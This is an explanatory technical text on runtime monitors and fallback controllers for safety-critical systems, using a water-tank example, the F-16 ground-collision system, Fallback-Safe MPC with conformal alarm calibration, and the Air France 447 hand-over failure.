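When refitting fails, trying again with the same model structure is dangerous because a wrong model may pass by luck. A model with a 5% chance of passing each independent test has about a 40% chance of passing at least once in ten attempts. AURORA allows two failed corrections before it reconsiders the type of controller. Ladnik's supervisor stops refitting and enters a predefined safe mode, which may be a backup controller, tighter operating limits or a shutdown. It may also switch to another model structure, but only one that engineers have validated in advance.

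### Recalibrating the monitors

Most of the tank's monitors depend on the old model or on data from before the clog, so accepting a new model means resetting them.

| Monitor | What to do after the refit |
|---|---|
| Residual limits and CUSUM | Estimate the noise again and restart the sums at zero |
| Coverage checks and martingales | Collect new calibration scores and restart the wealth at 1 |
| Input statistics | Build a new reference set, since the level is now about 5% higher at any given inflow |
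| Ensemble disagreement | Set a new threshold if the networks were retrained |
| Water balance | Nothing, because it does not use the model |

The new calibration data must come from after the change and must again be separate from the data used for the fit. Baumann and colleagues clear their monitor's moving average when learning starts and again when the new model is ready, so that old samples cannot trigger another refit.

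Even a successful refit leaves a small bias. With 100 samples, the tank's factor is typically off by 0.0025, which shifts every residual by about 0.5 mm. With h = 8, that shift cuts the CUSUM's average time between false alarms from 27 hours to about 12. Fitting the factor to 400 samples would halve the bias but take another 50 minutes.

Restarting a martingale after each refit adds to the total chance of a false alarm. If each run has at most a 1% chance of ever raising one, ten runs together have at most a 10% chance. To keep the overall limit at 1%, engineers can divide it among the runs in advance, for example by allowing 0.5% for the first run, 0.25% for the second, and half the previous run's limit for each later run.

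## Fallback control: switching to a safe controller in time

Refitting the tank's model takes more than half an hour, but some faults leave only seconds. A fallback controller then has to take over before anyone knows the cause. It prevents the accident if

detection delay + switching time + recovery time < time to the hazard.

Switching time runs from the alarm until the fallback controller controls the actuators. Recovery time runs from then until the plant stops approaching the hazard. The time to the hazard is how long the plant would take to reach it if the original controller carried on as before.

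### The timing condition on the tank

When the outlet closes at an inflow of 0.020, the level rises from 1.0 m at 2 cm per second and the tank overflows after 25 s. The first sample, at 10 s, is 200 mm above the prediction, so a single reading justifies an alarm. That leaves 15 s to shut the inflow. If the software reacts at once and the valve closes at a steady rate over 4 s, the inflow stops at 14 s, with the level at 1.24 m.

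The time available also depends on where the tank was when the outlet closed.

| Level and inflow when the outlet closes | Time to overflow | Left after the first sample |
|---|---|---|
| 1.00 m, 0.020 | 25 s | 15 s |
| 1.21 m, 0.022 (top of the normal range) | 13 s | 3 s |
| 1.39 m, 0.0236 (after the inflow rise) | 5 s | None |

In the second case, the 14 s total is slightly too long according to the formula. But the formula is cautious because the inflow falls while the valve is closing, and the level peaks at 1.47 m. In the third case, the tank overflows before the next sample, so no monitor can help, however accurate. Sampling every 2 s would prevent the overflow, and the level would peak at 1.48 m.

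The 2.5% clog needs no fallback because the level settles at 1.05 m, far below the rim. The CUSUM's 16-sample detection delay is therefore harmless, and shutting the inflow would stop production unnecessarily.

### Alarms that come too late

*Dual Stress* (Chahine, Abanes and colleagues, 2026) measured how often alarms come in time. The study simulated a small self-driving car crossing the paths of six others, and calculated the last moment at which braking could prevent each collision. An alarm counted as timely if it came at least 0.1 s before that moment.

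The study compared two kinds of monitor. One combined 15 detectors based on distances and speeds. The other used multipliers that the car's controller produces as a by-product of repeatedly solving an optimization problem with a constraint for each obstacle. Each multiplier shows how much effort it takes to avoid the corresponding obstacle.

Of 2,000 test runs, 309 ended in a collision that braking could have prevented. The distance monitor gave an alarm in time to brake in 47% of these, the multiplier monitor in 69%, and at least one of them in 75%. In the remaining 78 collisions, an alarm sounded, but typically 0.05 s too late for braking to prevent the collision. All 78 would count as successes if the only criterion were whether an alarm occurred.

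Chahine and colleagues then repeated the 85 runs in which only the multiplier monitor had raised an alarm in time, and applied full braking from the moment of the alarm. This prevented 82 of the collisions. They have not yet tested braking at times without an alarm, so it is unclear how much of the benefit came from the timing. They set each detector's threshold to allow false alarms in up to 10% of harmless runs, and few drivers would accept a car that brakes hard that often.

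Small delays elsewhere in the system matter too. When every measurement arrived 0.1 s late, preventable collisions rose from 309 to 969. *Contingency Planning for Safety-Critical Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a review, adds that a planner may not have time to find a safe path even after detecting a failure. One solution is to prepare the fallback beforehand.

### Run-time assurance

Run-time assurance is the general name for designs of this kind. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes a common version with four parts. The primary controller, such as a neural network or a human pilot, does the main job and may be too complex to verify. The backup controller does something much simpler, such as braking, so engineers can verify it thoroughly. A monitor checks whether the plant is about to leave the region in which the backup can keep it safe,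 and decision logic sends the plant either the primary or the backup command. This design lets engineers change the primary controller without repeating the safety verification.

The monitor has to switch to the safe controller well before anything goes wrong. No controller can keep a car travelling at 100 miles per hour from hitting a wall two feet ahead. A car with speed v and deceleration a needs a distance of v²/2a to stop, which is 25 m at 20 m/s and 8 m/s². If the brakes take half a second to act, the car needs another 10 m.

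Before accepting a command, the software can simulate one step of it followed by the backup manoeuvre. If the simulated plant stays within its limits and reaches a state known to be safe, such as a standstill, the software accepts the command. Otherwise, it switches to the backup. Engineers can also calculate the whole safe region in advance, which saves computation during operation but becomes impractical for complex plants.

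Switching in time depends on a model of the plant. If a wet road halves a car's braking to 4 m/s², its stopping distance doubles from 25 m to 50 m, and logic that assumes a dry road switches too late. *CoCoNav* (2026), which proposes a navigation method for robots in crowds, notes that guarantees for safety filters depend on the dynamics, the uncertainty model, the set of safe end states and the availability of the fallback. Shift indicators therefore have to cover the fallback's assumptions as well as the primary controller's. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, warns that a shared sensor, model or timing fault can invalidate both the decision to continue and the fallback.

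### The F-16 ground-collision system

In May 2016, a student pilot in an F-16 fighter lost consciousness during a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to less than 8,000 in under 10 seconds. The pilot did not respond to the cockpit warnings or the instructor's radio calls. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, in service since 2014, then rolled the wings level and pulled up less than 3,000 feet above the ground. At its average rate of descent, the aircraft would have fallen 3,000 feet in little more than three seconds.

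The system continually predicts the path the aircraft would follow if recovery began now. It compares this path with a terrain map and starts the recovery when the path would enter a safety buffer above the ground. This trigger does not depend on why the pilot has failed to pull up. The recovery is always the same manoeuvre, which makes it easier to verify and familiar to pilots.

According to Hobbs and colleagues, the designers ranked their requirements in the order "do no harm", "do not interfere" and "prevent collisions". Preventing collisions is the system's main purpose, but pilots can switch the system off, and one said that a single false recovery would probably make pilots switch it off. The system also stays inactive during landings and aerial refuelling, and when a subsystem it depends on has failed.

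To find out how late a recovery should start, researchers had pilots fly toward the ground and pull up when they no longer felt comfortable. Based on the results, a recovery does not count as a nuisance if it starts less than 1.5 s before the last possible moment. Starting this late is possible only because the recovery is automatic and its path is predictable.

### Always keeping a way out

The F-16 system needs accurate position and attitude readings throughout the recovery, but a vehicle that navigates by camera may lose this information just when it needs the fallback. Sinha, Schmerling and Pavone (2023), in *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC*, address this problem with model predictive control (MPC). They assume that a neural network estimates the vehicle's state x from images and may fail, but that a few simpler readings y, such as speed, remain correct.

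The method relies on a recovery set R, a set of allowed states in which a simple control rule π can keep the vehicle safe using only y. For every state x in R and every disturbance w within known limits, the next state

f(x, π(y), w)

must also be in R, where f describes the vehicle's dynamics. For a drone, R could consist of all states in which it has landed in a safe place, and the rule is to leave the motors off.

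At every step, the controller calculates a normal plan and a fallback plan that meet three conditions:

- Both plans begin with the same command.
- The fallback plan uses only the readings y.
- The fallback plan keeps the vehicle within its limits and ends in R, whatever the disturbances and whatever the error in the network's estimate, provided both stay within set bounds.

The vehicle carries out the shared command. If the monitor raises an alarm at the next step, the rest of the fallback plan is still valid, and the controller follows it without using the network again. If there is no alarm, following the rest of the fallback plan and then the rule π is a valid fallback for the new step. A solution therefore exists at every step if one existed at the start and the monitor catches the first excessive error.

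This can change how the vehicle behaves in normal operation. In one simulation, a drone had to cross a road without landing on it. With Fallback-Safe MPC, it slowed down near the edge, where it could still land on the near side, and crossed once it had a plan that reached the far side. A controller that looked for a fallback only after the camera failed had to crash-land on the road. Both drone simulations used a perfect monitor, so they tested only the planning.

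The same idea gives the tank a limit on its inflow. If the outlet closes just after a sample, water enters at the full rate for 10 s and then, on average, at half that rate for the 4 s in which the valve closes. With a base of 1 square metre, the tank stays below the rim if

level + 12 × inflow < 1.5.

At an inflow of 0.0236, the level must therefore stay below about 1.22 m. Even though the outlet is working, the controller would have to reduce the inflow within a couple of minutes after it rises, or the level would become too high for the fallback to act in time.

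The tank also shows a limit of the method. Sinha and colleagues guard against failures of perception but assume that the dynamics and the range of disturbances are known. A closed outlet changes the dynamics, and the inequality covers that change only because it allows for any outflow from zero upward. It would not cover a burst pipe that pours extra water into the tank.

### Calibrating the alarm on recorded failures

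The plan is useful only if the monitor raises the alarm in time. Sinha and colleagues start with any score that tends to rise when the network is unreliable, and use conformal prediction to set its threshold. They record trial runs in which the true state is known. From each run in which the network's error exceeds the tolerated bound, they keep the score at the moment this first happens. They leave out runs in which the error stays within the bound.

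With scores from 99 failures and a tolerance of 5%, the threshold is the fifth-lowest score, and the next failure under the same conditions has a 5% chance of scoring below it. Each run contributes only one score, which avoids correlated samples within a run. An earlier alarm can only reduce the chance of a miss or leave it unchanged.

The general bound, for a run in which a failure occurs, is

probability of a miss ≤ δ + 1/(N + 1) + TV,

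where δ is the chosen tolerance, N is the number of recorded failures, and TV measures how far failures in deployment differ from the recorded ones. To keep the first two terms within 5% in total, engineers need at least 20 failures. With exactly 20, the threshold has to be the lowest recorded score. With fewer, the procedure can meet the target only by raising an alarm all the time. If one run in ten contains a failure, collecting 20 takes about 200 runs.

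The bound does not limit false alarms. If the score is unrelated to the network's errors, the monitor still catches 95% of failures, but only by raising an alarm during most normal operation too.

### The taxiing tests

Sinha and colleagues tested the complete system in a flight simulator. An aircraft had to taxi along a runway while a network estimated its heading and distance from the centre line. The network had trained on 40,000 images from clear mornings, but rain, snow or other bad weather could set in during a test run. In an earlier demonstration without a fallback, rain made the aircraft leave the runway in all 20 runs.

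The score was an autoencoder's reconstruction error, and the fallback braked the aircraft to a stop. The allowed errors were 7° in heading and 1.3 m in position. The team used 100 runs for calibration and 900 for testing. The share of missed failures stayed within the bound at every tolerance the team tried, and false alarms were close to zero at tolerances as low as 5%. With a tolerance of 10%, the aircraft never left the runway. In over 80% of the runs in which it braked, it would have left the runway without the fallback. In the rest, the stop was unnecessary.

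This is strong evidence that the method can adapt an existing network's monitor to new conditions with far less data than retraining would need. The test runs differed from the network's training data, but their weather came from the same distribution as in the calibration runs, so TV was zero by design.

TV is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event. It ranges from 0 to 1. Suppose 30% of failures in deployment come from low sun, which never occurred during calibration, and these failures produce combinations of errors and scores that are absent from the calibration data. TV is then 0.3, and a bound of 5% rises to 35% because the monitor might miss every low-sun failure.

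Sinha and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can bound this term tightly without further assumptions. It grows under the kind of shift the monitor is supposed to detect. The guarantee is therefore useful for conditions engineers can foresee and test beforehand, such as taking an aircraft trained on American runways to Europe. It offers little for unforeseen conditions, where the monitor's performance depends on whether its score happens to rise.

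### Choosing a fallback in unfamiliar surroundings

A fixed recovery set can also become unsafe, for example when a drone is meant to land on a flat roof but the building is on fire. Ganai, Sinha and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Out-of-Distribution Failure Prevention via Multi-Modal Reasoning*, use AI models that interpret images and text to choose a fallback for the current surroundings. These models are too slow to consult in an emergency, so their system, FORTRESS, consults them during normal operation. On a real drone, finding possible landing sites took 5.8 s, and listing possible dangers took 4 to 16 s, depending on the model.

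FORTRESS stores a list of dangers in advance. After an alarm, it compares descriptions of nearby objects with that list, which takes about 0.01 s, and plans a path around the unsafe areas, which takes 1.3 s on average. A drone flying at 10 m/s covers 13 m during that planning. Unlike Fallback-Safe MPC, which already has a path when the alarm comes, FORTRESS has to find one, and there may be none. FORTRESS also takes the alarm as given.

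The system's ability to recognize dangers depended heavily on which model compared the descriptions. On data from a walking robot in a room under construction, three models achieved balanced accuracies (the average of the shares of safe and unsafe scenes classified correctly) of 90%, 73% and 66%. Picking the best model after seeing these results and reporting its accuracy would overstate how well the system is likely to do elsewhere.

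### Responses short of a full stop

Many alarms call for less than a full fallback. Slower operation and tighter limits both increase the time to the hazard. Halving the tank's inflow to 0.010 doubles the time to overflow from 1.0 m to 50 s, and at the normal inflow, each 10 cm off the level gains 5 s. A reasonable set of responses for the tank would be:

| Alarm | Response | Reason |
|---|---|---|
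| Water balance only | Keep running and inspect the meters | The model does not use the outflow meter |
| Small, persistent residuals | Keep running with a wider margin and consider a refit | The clog settles far below the rim |
| Ensemble disagreement | Reduce the inflow until the level is below 1.2 m | The networks have no training data above that level |
| One residual above 100 mm | Shut the inflow at once | A closed outlet leaves only seconds |

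A single bad level reading could trigger the last response, which shuts the inflow. But shutting it for one sample lowers the level by only about 0.2 m, which is much less serious than an overflow. The same rule could be disastrous for an aircraft engine.

Software can also try to correct the suspect component. *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (2026) uses recorded data to work out which true states could have produced a perception system's output. The car was safe in all 54 simulated driving scenarios with perfect perception, but in only nine with the learned system. The correction made 33 of the other 45 safe. In the remaining 12, the errors did not fit the recorded pattern, so the car would still have needed a fallback.

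*Calibrated Predictive Safety for Heterogeneous Robots* (2026) sets out a sequence of responses for a robot that has no acceptable action left. The robot first brakes to a stop, then tries backing up to a point where it had safe options, then searches more widely for a new plan, and finally calls a person. The paper recommends reporting how often each response occurs alongside the collision rate, because a robot that stops constantly can have no collisions and still be useless. Fixed-wing aircraft can't stop in flight, so Hobbs and colleagues suggest circling in a safe area.

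### Returning to normal operation

Hobbs and colleagues distinguish two ways to end a fallback. An unlatched system returns to the primary controller as soon as the alarm condition clears, while a latched system waits for a separate release condition, such as a fixed time, a particular state or a person's approval. The F-16 system continues its recovery until the aircraft is clear of the terrain and then gives control back.

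An unlatched system can switch back and forth between its normal and fallback controllers. Suppose the tank's fallback shuts the inflow whenever the level is above 1.25 m and reopens it below that. After the inflow rise, the level passes 1.25 m, drops to about 1.04 m in one sample with the valve shut, and climbs again when the valve reopens. The cycle repeats about every two minutes and wears out the valve. A lower reopening level would make the cycle longer but would not end it, because the inflow is still too high each time the valve opens. It is better to release the fallback only when the supply has returned to 0.022 or less.

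Another way to avoid switching is to adjust the command gradually, as safety filters like the ensemble-based one described earlier do. On the tank, the earlier inequality would limit the inflow to (1.5 − level)/12. At 1.1 m, the limit is 0.033 and has no effect. After the inflow increases, the level rises and the limit tightens until inflow and outflow balance at about 1.23 m. The tank keeps running, and the fallback could still only just prevent an overflow if the outlet closed. In practice, engineers would add a margin for noise.

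An alarm can also clear while its cause remains. An aircraft that has stopped on the runway no longer drifts off the centre line, but its camera may be as unreliable as before. Fallback-Safe MPC doesn't allow a return to normal operation, because its calibration covers only the first failure in a run. Sinha and colleagues leave the statistics of later failures to future work. *Physical AI* points out that reaching a safe state does not complete the task, but until that work is done, someone has to establish that the cause has gone before the system restarts.

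### Handing over to people: Air France 447

Many systems rely on a person as the fallback. On 1 June 2009, an Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris crashed into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. The monitors detected the fault within seconds, but the hand-over to the pilots failed, according to the *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012) by BEA, the French civil aviation safety investigation authority.

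The aircraft had three independent measurements of airspeed, and its flight-control computers normally used the middle value. If one differed too much from the others, the computers dropped it and averaged the remaining two. If those also disagreed, the computers rejected both. A second check detected any fall in measured airspeed of more than 30 knots within one second. At about 2:10 a.m., ice crystals probably blocked the probes that measure airspeed, and the readings became inconsistent. The autopilot and automatic thrust disconnected, and the flight controls changed to a mode with fewer protections, in which the computers no longer prevented the pilots from stalling the aircraft by raising the nose so far that the wings lost lift.

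The aircraft was still flyable. The procedure for unreliable airspeed was to hold a suitable pitch and thrust until the readings recovered, and crews in earlier incidents had kept control, often without following this procedure. This time, the pilot flying pulled the nose up, and the aircraft climbed and lost speed. The speed on the left display was correct again after 29 s, but a continuous stall warning began 46 s after the autopilot disconnected. The crew never recognized the stall, and the aircraft hit the sea less than four minutes later.

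The BEA found several causes, including the pilot's inputs, poor coordination under stress and a lack of training in manual flight at high altitude. The design of the hand-over also contributed in at least three ways.

The displays listed the consequences of the fault, such as the loss of the autopilot, but did not show the crew that the computers had rejected the airspeeds. One message gave a maximum speed, which may have encouraged the pilots to fear flying too fast. A monitor that detects inconsistent sensors should identify them and show which readings are still reliable.

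The flight director, which shows pilots where to steer, disappeared and then came back on its own when two airspeed readings agreed, whereas the autopilot would have stayed off until someone pressed a button. The flight director returned in a different mode and at times indicated a climb, which BEA considers likely to have influenced the pilot. A latched design would have kept it off until the crew chose to use it again.

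The stall warning depended on the angle between the wings and the oncoming air, which the computers treated as invalid when the measured speed was below 60 knots, so the warning went silent deep in the stall. When the pilot correctly lowered the nose, the speed rose and the warning returned. On at least two occasions, he then pulled the nose up and the warning stopped again. Recovery was probably no longer possible by then, but other monitors can have the same design flaw. A monitor that loses its input should report that it cannot judge the situation or keep its last alarm active, because operators can mistake silence for safety.

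The timing condition should include human response time, including the time needed to understand what has happened. BEA concluded that the safety model had wrongly assumed that a surprised crew would control the flight path first and then diagnose the fault quickly. Where possible, the automatic fallback should therefore bring the plant to a state it can hold before alerting an operator. On the tank, an operator would have 15 s to respond to an alarm about the closed outlet. If the software shuts the inflow first, the level stays at 1.24 m and the operator can take an hour to find the blockage.
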